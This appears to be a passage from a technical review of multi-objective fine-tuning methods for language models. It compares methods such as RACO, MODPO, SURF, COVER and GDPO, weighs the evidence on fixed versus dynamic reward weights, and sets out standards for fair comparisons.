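With equal weights, RACO turns clarity's loss into a gain and keeps most of the progress on accuracy. With 80% of the weight on accuracy, it reduces the loss of clarity but doesn't prevent it, because the correction can't move far enough from the weighted sum. (The cap has no effect in either case, since the whole correction already goes to clarity.)

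Chen and colleagues prove that any point RACO converges to is also a critical point of the weighted loss, meaning that the gradient of that loss is zero there. The user's weights therefore still determine where RACO can converge, which isn't true of MGDA. If the weighted loss had only one critical point, RACO would converge to the same point as training with fixed weights. Any lasting advantage over fixed weights must come from reaching a different critical point or from stopping before training converges. The proof assumes exact gradients and doesn't cover training on small batches.

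In their worked example, the cap speeds up progress on the weighted sum by doing less to protect the minor objective. The two objectives disagree on every pair, and the user gives them weights of 0.05 and 0.95. Without the cap, CAGrad's correction points partly against the weighted gradient. Over 100 steps, the weighted loss falls from 0.46 to 0.27 without the cap and to 0.22 with it, while plain gradient descent on the weighted sum reaches 0.20. The loss on the minor objective rises from 1.41 to 1.77 without the cap and to 2.19 with it.

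Chen and colleagues tested RACO on summaries of Reddit posts, with quality and conciseness as objectives. Annotators had judged which summary in each pair was better, and the shorter one counted as more concise. In 60% of the 92,858 pairs, annotators preferred the longer summary. The two DPO gradients for such a pair point in exactly opposite directions, so any improvement on both objectives has to come from the other pairs or from the model's generalization.

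The RACO paper compared RACO with AMoPO, a 2025 method that also does without a reward model, and with a fixed weighted sum of the DPO losses, training Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B with five sets of weights. RACO had the best Pareto front on both models. On Llama, with 80% of the weight on quality, all three methods improved quality but only RACO also improved conciseness. These results measure how strongly the model preferred the winning summary in 2,000 held-out pairs, which doesn't show how good its own summaries were. RACO also did better in a separate test that scored generated summaries for quality and faithfulness, most clearly when one objective had much more weight than the other.

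The safety results are more mixed. GPT-5.1 compared RACO's answers with those of the two baselines on four models. With 80% of the weight on helpfulness, RACO's win rates ranged from 53.0% to 76.5%. With equal weights, they ranged from 47.0% to 71.1%, and three of the eight were below 50%. All sixteen win rates are consistent with 166 judgments each. If so, a win rate must differ from 50% by about 8 points to rule out chance. Eight of the sixteen do, all in RACO's favour. Chen and colleagues also tuned $c$ for each model family, from 0.4 to 0.8, while the fixed weighted sum has no such setting.

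### Leaving the choice until use

RACO and P-GAPO need a new training run for each set of weights. Other methods let a developer or user change the trade-off after training.

Rewarded soups, from 2023, start with one model per objective, all fine-tuned from the same starting model. To get a compromise, a developer averages their parameters:

$$\theta = \lambda\,\theta_{acc} + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{cla}$$

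Any value of $\lambda$ gives a new model without further training. But averaging parameters differs from averaging behaviour. In the earlier example of a very limited model that makes each of two sentences precise with probability $p$, the accuracy specialist has $p = 1$ and the clarity specialist has $p = 0$. Averaging their parameters gives $p = 0.5$, which scores 0.25 on both objectives. Sending half the prompts to each specialist would score 0.5 on both.

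Li and colleagues tested a soup of the helpfulness-only and harmlessness-only models from their table. Its front lay entirely inside those of fixed weights and P-GAPO. One of the souped models gave very harmful answers and the other refused most prompts, so they may have moved too far apart for their average to work well. The soup's front took two training runs, and each of the other fronts took four.

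MODPO, from 2024, extends DPO to several objectives. We can derive its loss from DPO's implicit reward, which under a weighted sum stands for the whole total. Subtracting the clarity part and dividing by accuracy's weight leaves the accuracy reward. In the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ on accuracy becomes

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta\,\Delta - w_{cla}\,\big(r_{cla}(y_1) - r_{cla}(y_2)\big)}{w_{acc}}\right)$$

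Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $\Delta$ is the log of the ratio of $y_1$'s current probability to its reference probability, minus the same quantity for $y_2$. Training fits this expression to pairs that annotators compared on accuracy, and a separate reward model supplies the clarity scores.

Suppose annotators prefer the correct coat answer B to the clear but wrong C as strongly as a one-point lead implies. B's clarity score is 0.4 lower, so with equal weights the fitted model has $\beta\,\Delta = 0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3$. This equals B's lead in the ordinary weighted sum, so MODPO has the same target policy as fixed weights and reaches the same trade-offs. The clarity scores in the formula don't depend on the weights, so one clarity model works for every weighting, although Chen and colleagues write that MODPO needs separate reward models for different weightings. Each weighting still needs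 its own DPO run.

Rewards-in-Context, also from 2024, replaces these repeated runs with one conditioned model. Developers write each training answer's scores into its prompt and fine-tune the model to produce answers that match, so that users can later request particular scores. The method suits clarity better than accuracy. A model that has learned to write both plainly and densely can switch between the two on request, but requesting an accuracy of 1.0 doesn't enable it to solve problems beyond its ability. A request for top scores on both objectives may also be unlike anything in the training data.

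HyperDPO, later published as COS-DPO (2025), gives the model the weights instead of target scores. During training, the program draws different weights, feeds them to the model and uses them to combine the DPO losses. If the model has enough capacity, its behaviour at each setting should match that of a model trained with those weights fixed. A 2025 successor based on reinforcement learning, *One Model for All*, likewise trains a single language model to follow users' stated preferences. The researcher He, who helped develop both that method and PAMA, writes with Maghsudi that such approaches are still difficult to scale to models with billions of parameters.

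### Spacing the solutions evenly

Evenly spaced reward weights often don't produce models that differ usefully, which is a problem for a developer who wants to offer users five models, or five settings of one model. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) traces this problem to how fast the best solution moves along the Pareto front as the weight changes.

Suppose a model chooses between answer A, with rewards of 1 for accuracy and 0 for clarity, and answer B, with the opposite rewards. The starting model gives both equally often, and the KL penalty has a strength of $\beta = 0.1$. With a weight $w$ on accuracy, the best policy gives A with probability

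$$p(w) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(2w-1)/\beta}}$$

Weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 lead to average accuracies of 0.00, 0.01, 0.50, 0.99 and 1.00, so five training runs produce only three noticeably different models. The solution changes about 38 times as fast with the weight near 0.5 as it does near 0.25.

SURF measures the distance travelled along the front. If $v(w)$ is the speed at weight $w$, the fraction of the front covered by that weight is

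$$\Phi(w) = \frac{\int_0^w v(u)\,du}{\int_0^1 v(u)\,du}$$

To get $N+1$ evenly spaced solutions, a developer uses the weights at which $\Phi$ equals $0, 1/N, 2/N, \ldots, 1$. In the example, these weights are 0, 0.445, 0.5, 0.555 and 1, and they give accuracies of 0.00, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1.00. A developer can also choose particular positions on the front.

For a language model, nobody knows $\Phi$ in advance, so SURF estimates it. SURF trains at one set of weights, measures the distances between neighbouring results, chooses better weights and continues training from its existing models. If we connect neighbouring points with straight lines in the example, the second model's accuracy rises from 0.01 to 0.07, 0.18 and 0.24 over four rounds, approaching 0.25. Jiang and colleagues prove that, with two objectives and under smoothness and convexity conditions, the estimation error shrinks steadily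 to a floor proportional to $1/N^2$. On bandit problems, simulated control tasks and language-model alignment, they report more even coverage than other methods achieve with the same training budget.

The method spaces out only the trade-offs that weighted sums can reach, and it relies on the solution changing smoothly with the weights, which in the example requires the KL penalty. When the front is curved, which points count as evenly spaced also depends on the graders' units. Evenly spaced models may not be what a developer needs, either. A drug-dosage service has no use for a model with an accuracy of 0.25 and would benefit more from several settings between 0.95 and 1.

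### Training runs and user choices

The table lists what it takes to offer $K$ different trade-offs between $m$ objectives.

| Method | Training runs | What people specify |
|---|---|---|
| MGDA, PAMA | One, for a single trade-off | Nothing about the trade-off |
| GAPO | One, for a single trade-off | The power $p$ |
| P-GAPO | $K$ | Weights, before training |
| RACO | $K$ | Weights and the radius $c$, before training |
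| MODPO | $K$, plus $m-1$ reward models | Weights, before training |
| Rewarded soups | $m$ | Averaging shares, after training |
| Rewards-in-Context | One | Target scores, at use |
| HyperDPO | One | Weights, at use |
| SURF | $K$ per round, continuing from earlier models | The number of solutions or their positions |

The amount of computation per run differs between rows. MGDA, GAPO and RACO calculate a separate gradient for each objective, and a conditioned model has to learn many behaviours in one run. The single-run methods also save storage, since five separate versions of an 8-billion-parameter model take up about 80 gigabytes at 16-bit precision.

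The amount of testing doesn't fall in the same way. If users can move a slider between accuracy and clarity, the developer has to measure accuracy across the whole range, because a conditioned model may follow some settings better than others. For subjects such as medicine, the developer can restrict the slider to settings that meet a minimum accuracy on held-out questions.

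## Fixed against dynamic weights: the head-to-head evidence

Most of the evidence for dynamic weights comes from the papers that introduce them, and many of those papers compare the new rule with only a few fixed weight settings. Lu and Jiang ran a broader comparison. They trained models with nine existing algorithms under one procedure and added their own controller, COVER.

### Ten methods under one procedure

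Only one of the ten, the plain weighted sum with equal weights, keeps its weights fixed. Four others combine rewards: Lu and colleagues' gradient rule, a Lagrangian multiplier method, a smooth Tchebycheff method and PAMA. Four combine gradients. One of these is MGDA, and the other three also come from multi-task learning:

- GradNorm adjusts the weights until the lengths of the weighted gradients match a set of targets. An objective whose loss has fallen less gets a higher target.
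- Nash-MTL looks for weights $\alpha_m$ with $\alpha_m \langle g_m, d\rangle = 1$ for every objective, where $g_m$ is the objective's gradient and $d$ is the combined update. An objective that the update barely helps therefore gets a large weight. With the earlier gradients of (2, 0) for accuracy and (−0.6, 0.8) for clarity, accuracy gets a third of the weight, and the update points in the same direction as GAPO's with $p = 1$.
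- FAMO tries to make the logarithms of all the losses fall at the same rate. It measures how much each loss changed after a step and adjusts the weights accordingly.

GradNorm and FAMO may be at a disadvantage in the reinforcement learning used here. In supervised learning, a falling loss means the network is getting better at a task. Here, the loss is built from advantages, which average about zero however good the model is, so it barely reflects progress on an objective. Poor results are therefore weak evidence against either method in its original setting.

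Lu and Jiang trained nine models and used six datasets, but not in every combination. They report all ten methods on only two datasets, MATH-500 and IFEval, which tests instruction following. For the other four, they compare equal fixed weights with COVER.

### MATH-500: the model mattered more than the method

Lu and Jiang ran ten methods on MATH-500, once on each of three small models. The table shows how many methods caused interference under the paper's definition, with REINFORCE (no clipping) and with GRPO. Accuracy was the only objective harmed.

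| Model | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruction-tuned | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

(The GRPO column adds up to 20, although the paper's main text counts 21.)

The instruction-tuned model solved 48% of the test problems before training. PAMA barely changed it. Under the other nine methods, eight of which used changing weights, the model's accuracy peaked between 53% and 58%, then fell to between 38% and 46%, below where it started. Its answers also shrank under these methods, from 530 tokens to between 90 and 340.

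On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, PAMA never learned the task, and the other eight existing methods each lost at least 0.10 from their peak accuracy. MGDA lost the most, 0.42. COVER lost 0.04 and ended at an accuracy of 0.42. Only the Lagrangian and Tchebycheff methods ended higher, at 0.44, and their answers were three to four times as long as COVER's.

The settings may explain why these two methods stayed more accurate. In the Lagrangian runs, accuracy was the main objective, with a constant weight of 1. Clarity and conciseness had targets of 0.9, but their multipliers started at zero, so the method began by training on accuracy alone. With a step size of 0.01, a steady shortfall of 0.3 in conciseness would raise its multiplier to only 0.3 after 100 steps.

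The pseudocode for the Tchebycheff method describes a weighted sum with changing weights, unlike the rule in the earlier three-answer example, which scores each answer by its largest shortfall. After each batch, the method raises each objective's weight in proportion to the gap between that objective's average and the best score so far. If accuracy stays at 0.5 and clarity at 0.95, accuracy's weight grows to about 90 times clarity's within 100 steps.

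Both methods thus favoured accuracy more than equal weights do. A weighted sum with most of its fixed weight on accuracy might have been just as accurate and also given longer answers. Lu and Jiang didn't train one on MATH-500, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the benefit came from changing the weights and how much from giving accuracy more weight.

The strongest evidence against fixed weights comes from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Under REINFORCE, eight methods improved all three objectives, PAMA again failed to learn, and only the equal fixed weights caused interference. With those weights, accuracy fell 0.20 from its peak. With COVER, it fell 0.04 and ended at 0.65, the highest of the ten methods. Under GRPO, however, the fixed weights caused no interference on this model, and accuracy ended at 0.62 with both fixed weights and COVER. The interference may therefore depend on the training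 algorithm, or it may have been the result of one unlucky run.

### What repeated runs changed

Lu and Jiang repeated part of the MATH-500 comparison on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base with three runs per method. The numbers after the ± signs are standard deviations across runs.

| Training | Final accuracy | Fall from peak | Clarity | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal fixed weights | 0.359 ± 0.050 | 0.141 | 0.992 | 113 |
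| Lu and colleagues' gradient rule | 0.361 ± 0.018 | 0.135 | 0.994 | 112 |
| COVER, default targets | 0.353 ± 0.019 | 0.157 | 0.996 | 120 |
| Accuracy only | 0.535 ± 0.017 | 0.059 | 0.893 | 505 |

The three joint methods are indistinguishable, and COVER's clear lead in the single run has disappeared. The single runs were longer, at up to 560 steps instead of 315, but that could explain the difference only if accuracy had climbed again late in training.

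With an accuracy target of 0.40, COVER beat equal weights (0.435 to 0.358). The difference is about 2.5 times its standard error, but with three runs per method it would have to be about 2.8 times to be significant at the 5% level, so this is only suggestive evidence that COVER is better at this target.

The best target also didn't carry over to a larger model. On Qwen2.5-7B-Base, again with three runs per setting, the results were as follows.

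| COVER's target for accuracy | Accuracy at step 210 | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal fixed weights) | 0.307 ± 0.171 | 0.299 ± 0.212 |
| 0.10 | 0.457 ± 0.025 | 0.449 ± 0.049 |
| 0.20 | 0.483 ± 0.035 | 0.276 ± 0.247 |
| 0.30 | 0.433 ± 0.178 | 0.453 ± 0.118 |
| 0.40 | 0.160 ± 0.277 | 0.401 ± 0.126 |

The target that worked best on the small model gave the lowest accuracy at step 210 on this one. Lu and Jiang recommend a target of 0.10 for this model because only that target both reduced the drop reliably and ended above the fixed weights. But the final gain of 0.15 is only about 1.2 standard errors, because the fixed-weight runs varied so much. The more noticeable benefit is that the runs with a target of 0.10 ended close together.

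### IFEval: unequal fixed weights as competitors

On IFEval, Lu and Jiang trained the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B three times with each method. They also tested three sets of unequal fixed weights, listed here in the order helpfulness, instruction following and conciseness. The last column is the unweighted average of the three scores.

| Method | Helpfulness | Following instructions | Conciseness | Average |
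|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, equal | 0.715 | 0.693 | 0.904 | 0.771 |
| Fixed, 0.34 / 0.35 / 0.31 | 0.764 | 0.676 | 0.863 | 0.768 |
| Fixed, 0.45 / 0.30 / 0.25 | 0.954 | 0.626 | 0.923 | 0.834 |
| Fixed, 0.55 / 0.25 / 0.20 | 0.993 | 0.612 | 0.957 | 0.854 |
| Lu and colleagues' gradient rule | 0.718 | 0.707 | 0.899 | 0.775 |
| COVER | 0.729 | 0.714 | 0.890 | 0.778 |
| Lagrangian | 0.736 | 0.755 | 0.582 | 0.691 |
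| Tchebycheff | 0.000 | 0.241 | 1.000 | 0.414 |
| PAMA | 0.969 | 0.258 | 0.068 | 0.432 |
| MGDA | 1.000 | 0.541 | 0.959 | 0.833 |
| GradNorm | 0.921 | 0.675 | 0.772 | 0.789 |
| Nash-MTL | 0.628 | 0.674 | 0.961 | 0.754 |
| FAMO | 0.998 | 0.485 | 0.987 | 0.823 |

The fixed weights 0.55 / 0.25 / 0.20 gave the highest average score. Helpfulness was within 0.01 of both MGDA and FAMO, and conciseness was within 0.03. Instruction following was 0.07 higher than with MGDA and 0.13 higher than with FAMO.

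Equal weights are a poor way to maximize the equally weighted average, even though that is their purpose. Better weights can therefore help a model that hasn't reached its optimum in training, but on this task they could stay fixed throughout the run.

Lu and Jiang point out that COVER improved instruction following over equal weights, while none of the three unequal fixed settings did. However, two of those settings moved weight to helpfulness, the third used COVER's own average weights, and none gave instruction following more than 0.35 of the weight. A developer who cared most about instruction following would try 0.5 or 0.6. Without those runs, we can't tell whether fixed weights could match COVER's 0.714 or the Lagrangian method's 0.755.

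The rewards also make the methods harder to compare. The helpfulness reward is only a word count, and the conciseness threshold depends on the run's own earlier answers. If a method produces long answers early in training, its threshold is looser later, so two methods can get the same conciseness score with answers of different lengths.

The Tchebycheff run ended with one-token answers. Once every answer in a rollout group is that short, the helpfulness scores hardly differ, so raising the weight on helpfulness can't bring longer answers back. The Lagrangian run fell 0.27 short of its conciseness target of 0.85. At a step size of 0.01, the multiplier rose by less than 0.003 per step, so it had little chance of correcting the shortfall.

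Nash-MTL's helpfulness score had a standard deviation of 0.307 across runs, so a single run could have made it look like one of the best methods or one of the worst.

Researchers in multi-task learning have had a similar dispute. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, found that simply adding the task losses, together with standard regularization, matched or beat more complex optimizers. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, compared specialized optimizers with a sweep of fixed weights and found no improvement over the sweep. These results are a reason to compare dynamic weights with strong fixed baselines, but most of them concern supervised learning, where a network gets a useful gradient even for a task it performs badly, whereas a language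 model trained by reinforcement learning gets no such signal if it never samples a correct answer.

### GDPO in three sets of hands

GDPO keeps its weights fixed during training, but several papers use it as a baseline for rules that change them, so it matters whether its results hold up. They mostly do on tool calling, where three teams each used two models to compare GDPO with GRPO on summed rewards. GDPO was more accurate in five of the six comparisons, by 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points. In the sixth, from *SAW*, it was 0.7 points less accurate.

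The results in mathematics contradict each other. Liu and colleagues found GDPO ahead on all three of their models, by an average of 3.2, 0.6 and 0.3 points over five benchmarks. Jiang and colleagues, who used GDPO as a baseline for DVAO, found it behind by 25.6 points on Qwen3-4B-Base and 31.6 points on Qwen3-8B-Base. After GDPO training, the larger model solved 35.1% of the MATH-500 problems, down from 69.2% before training, and none of the 2025 AIME problems.

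Jiang and colleagues describe this as accuracy given up for shorter answers, but the cause was probably a problem in training. The models' answers averaged around 800 tokens at the start of training, and the limit was 4,000. Other methods kept at least 96% of answers within the limit and still became more accurate than the starting model.

The two teams used different settings:

| Setting | Liu and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues |
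|---|---|---|
| Starting models | Two DeepSeek-R1 versions and Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base |
| Answers over the limit before training | 33% to 63% | 6% to 10% |
| Prompts per batch | 512 | 128 |
| Answers per prompt | 16 | 16 |
| Dynamic sampling | Yes | Not mentioned |

Dynamic sampling replaces prompts on which all the answers are right or all are wrong. Another difference is that Jiang and colleagues' models nearly always met the length limit from the start. Separate normalization turns a rare failure into a large deviation, so the length reward could have had too much influence. But neither difference can explain the collapse by itself, because Jiang and colleagues also trained models under the same settings with separate normalization but without GDPO's batch step, and those models did well in mathematics. The table gives average accuracy for each version.

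| Task and model | Before training | Summed rewards | Separate normalization, no batch step | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B | 25.8% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 13.4% |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 33.3% | 46.3% | 45.4% | 14.7% |
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-3B | 36.1% | 51.0% | 53.5% | 52.7% |
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-7B | 47.8% | 58.4% | 44.3% | 60.1% |

The last row reverses the pattern. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the version without the batch step ended below the untrained model, while GDPO did well. This agrees with Liu and colleagues, who found that training sometimes failed to converge without the step. The failure in tool calling could be one bad run, but in mathematics both runs went badly, which is harder to attribute to chance.

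In theory, the batch step should do little harm. The advantages in each rollout group already average zero, so subtracting the batch average changes nothing. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation multiplies every advantage by the same factor. If accuracy varies on half the prompts and length on a tenth, and the two are uncorrelated, that factor is about 2.6 with weights of 0.5 each. AdamW cancels most of this uniform scaling, as it does with DVAO.

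The software may differ from the formula by averaging over tokens, which would give long answers more weight. Suppose a wrong answer with 4,000 tokens has an advantage of −1 and a correct one with 1,000 tokens has +1. The average over tokens is −0.6, and subtracting it changes the advantages to −0.4 and +1.6. The subtraction also gives +0.6 to every answer in groups where no reward varies, so training would reinforce those answers even though the graders supplied no information about them. Neither paper shows that this happened. Running Liu and colleagues' released code on Jiang and colleagues' models and data would check this directly.

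Until someone explains the collapse, DVAO's lead over GDPO in mathematics is no evidence for dynamic weights.

### What a fair test needs

A fair comparison starts with a grid of fixed weights, spaced widely enough to change the model's behaviour. It should also include the average and final weights from the dynamic run. Another control would replay the weights from one dynamic run in a run with a different random seed. If the replay does as well as the original, the benefit came from the schedule of weights rather than from adjusting them in response to feedback during training.

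A fair comparison also gives fixed and dynamic weights the same tuning budget. Testing five fixed settings takes five runs, so a dynamic rule that only ties with the best of them would still save four, as long as its own settings need no search. COVER's settings evidently do need one, given how differently the targets worked on the two models. Moskovitz and colleagues handled this well in their work on constraints by allowing both approaches ten preliminary runs.

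Researchers should choose the best setting using validation data. Suppose five settings are equally good and single runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.04. The best of the five will look about 0.047 better than it is, which is as large as many of the gains in this field. Noise also inflates the fall from peak accuracy, because the fall is the highest of many noisy measurements minus an average. If accuracy held steady and single measurements varied by 0.025, the highest of 60 would still be about 0.058 above the average, which is nearly the whole fall that Lu and Jiang measured for training on accuracy alone.

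Three runs per method are too few to detect small differences. With a standard deviation of 0.04 between runs, a test needs about ten runs per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.05.

Researchers should compare whole fronts, because two methods often end at different trade-offs. On the small model, COVER's best setting reached an accuracy of 0.435 at 189 tokens, and equal weights reached 0.358 at 116 tokens. A developer could also reach 189 tokens by sending a random 19% of prompts to the accuracy-only model and the rest to the equal-weights model, with an expected accuracy of about 0.39. COVER's gain over that mixture is 0.044, or about one and a half standard errors, compared with 0.077 over equal weights alone.

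Adding a length reward lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy in Jiang and colleagues' mathematics runs, from 52.6% when trained on accuracy alone to 47.5% with DVAO and 46.3% with summed rewards. DVAO thus avoided about a fifth of the loss seen with summed rewards. On Qwen3-4B, DVAO reached 42.2%, higher than the 39.9% from training on accuracy alone. In tool calling, adding the format reward made both models more accurate, and Qwen2.5-3B rose from 36.6% to 51.0% with summed rewards. The two rewards clearly helped each other there, so the task provides little evidence of how a method handles conflicting objectives.

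Clarity should be tested with human readers, because the rule used on MATH-500 scored all three joint methods above 0.99 and so can't rank them. In a better test, each reader would see one explanation, without knowing which method produced it, and then answer a question about it. If 80% of readers answer correctly with one method and 70% with another, about 300 readers per method would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

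The next table applies these standards to five of the studies. Liu and colleagues compare two ways of normalizing, both with fixed weights.

| Study | Fixed settings tried | Runs per setting | Whole front compared | Readers tested clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and Jiang | One on MATH-500, four on IFEval | Three in most tables, one in the ten-method MATH-500 comparison | No | No |
| Lu and colleagues | Three | Three under REINFORCE, with only the fastest reported | Partly | No |
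| *SAW* | One | Not stated | No | No |
| Jiang and colleagues | Five | Not stated | Yes | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Four, on one model | Five for tool calling, not stated for mathematics | Partly | No |

None of the five meets every standard. Jiang and colleagues have the best grid, and their result favours DVAO, in which the developer's fixed weights set the balance between objectives on each prompt. The result is therefore better evidence for scaling the updates differently than for shifting weight between objectives.

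### When changing the weights helped

The results so far suggest the following conditions. Several rest on single runs.

- **Gradual decline: some help.** On the Python tasks in MBPP, the pass rate fell slowly enough for COVER to slow the fall, but programs became less concise. Lu and Jiang acknowledge that COVER protects a declining objective at the cost of conciseness and doesn't improve every objective.
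- **Badly chosen starting weights: probable help.** A rule that moves away from poor weights can beat them, but on IFEval a better fixed setting also improved the average, and by more.
- **Objectives that improve together: little difference.** On GSM8K, COVER raised the weight on accuracy in 77% of steps, yet no objective ended more than 0.02 below its level with fixed weights. Qwen3-1.7B-Base trained with GRPO gave the same picture.
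- **Sudden collapse: no help.** On the news summaries in XSum, coverage lost nearly half its value in the first ten steps and collapsed again near step 100. COVER had raised coverage's share of the weight from a third to only 35% by step 10 and 40% by step 100. Coverage ended as low as with fixed weights, and faithfulness ended lower, at 0.737 instead of 0.794.
- **A misleading signal: harm.** Quark's first rule read a mastered format as a reason to cut its weight, and the model forgot the format. MGDA lost more accuracy on MATH-500 than equal weights did, which fits its habit of limiting every objective's gain to that of the one with the shortest gradient.
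- **Aggressive adjustment of a larger model: possible harm.** On Qwen2.5-7B-Base, COVER's highest target gave lower accuracy at step 210 than fixed weights did, although it ended higher and both sets of runs varied widely.
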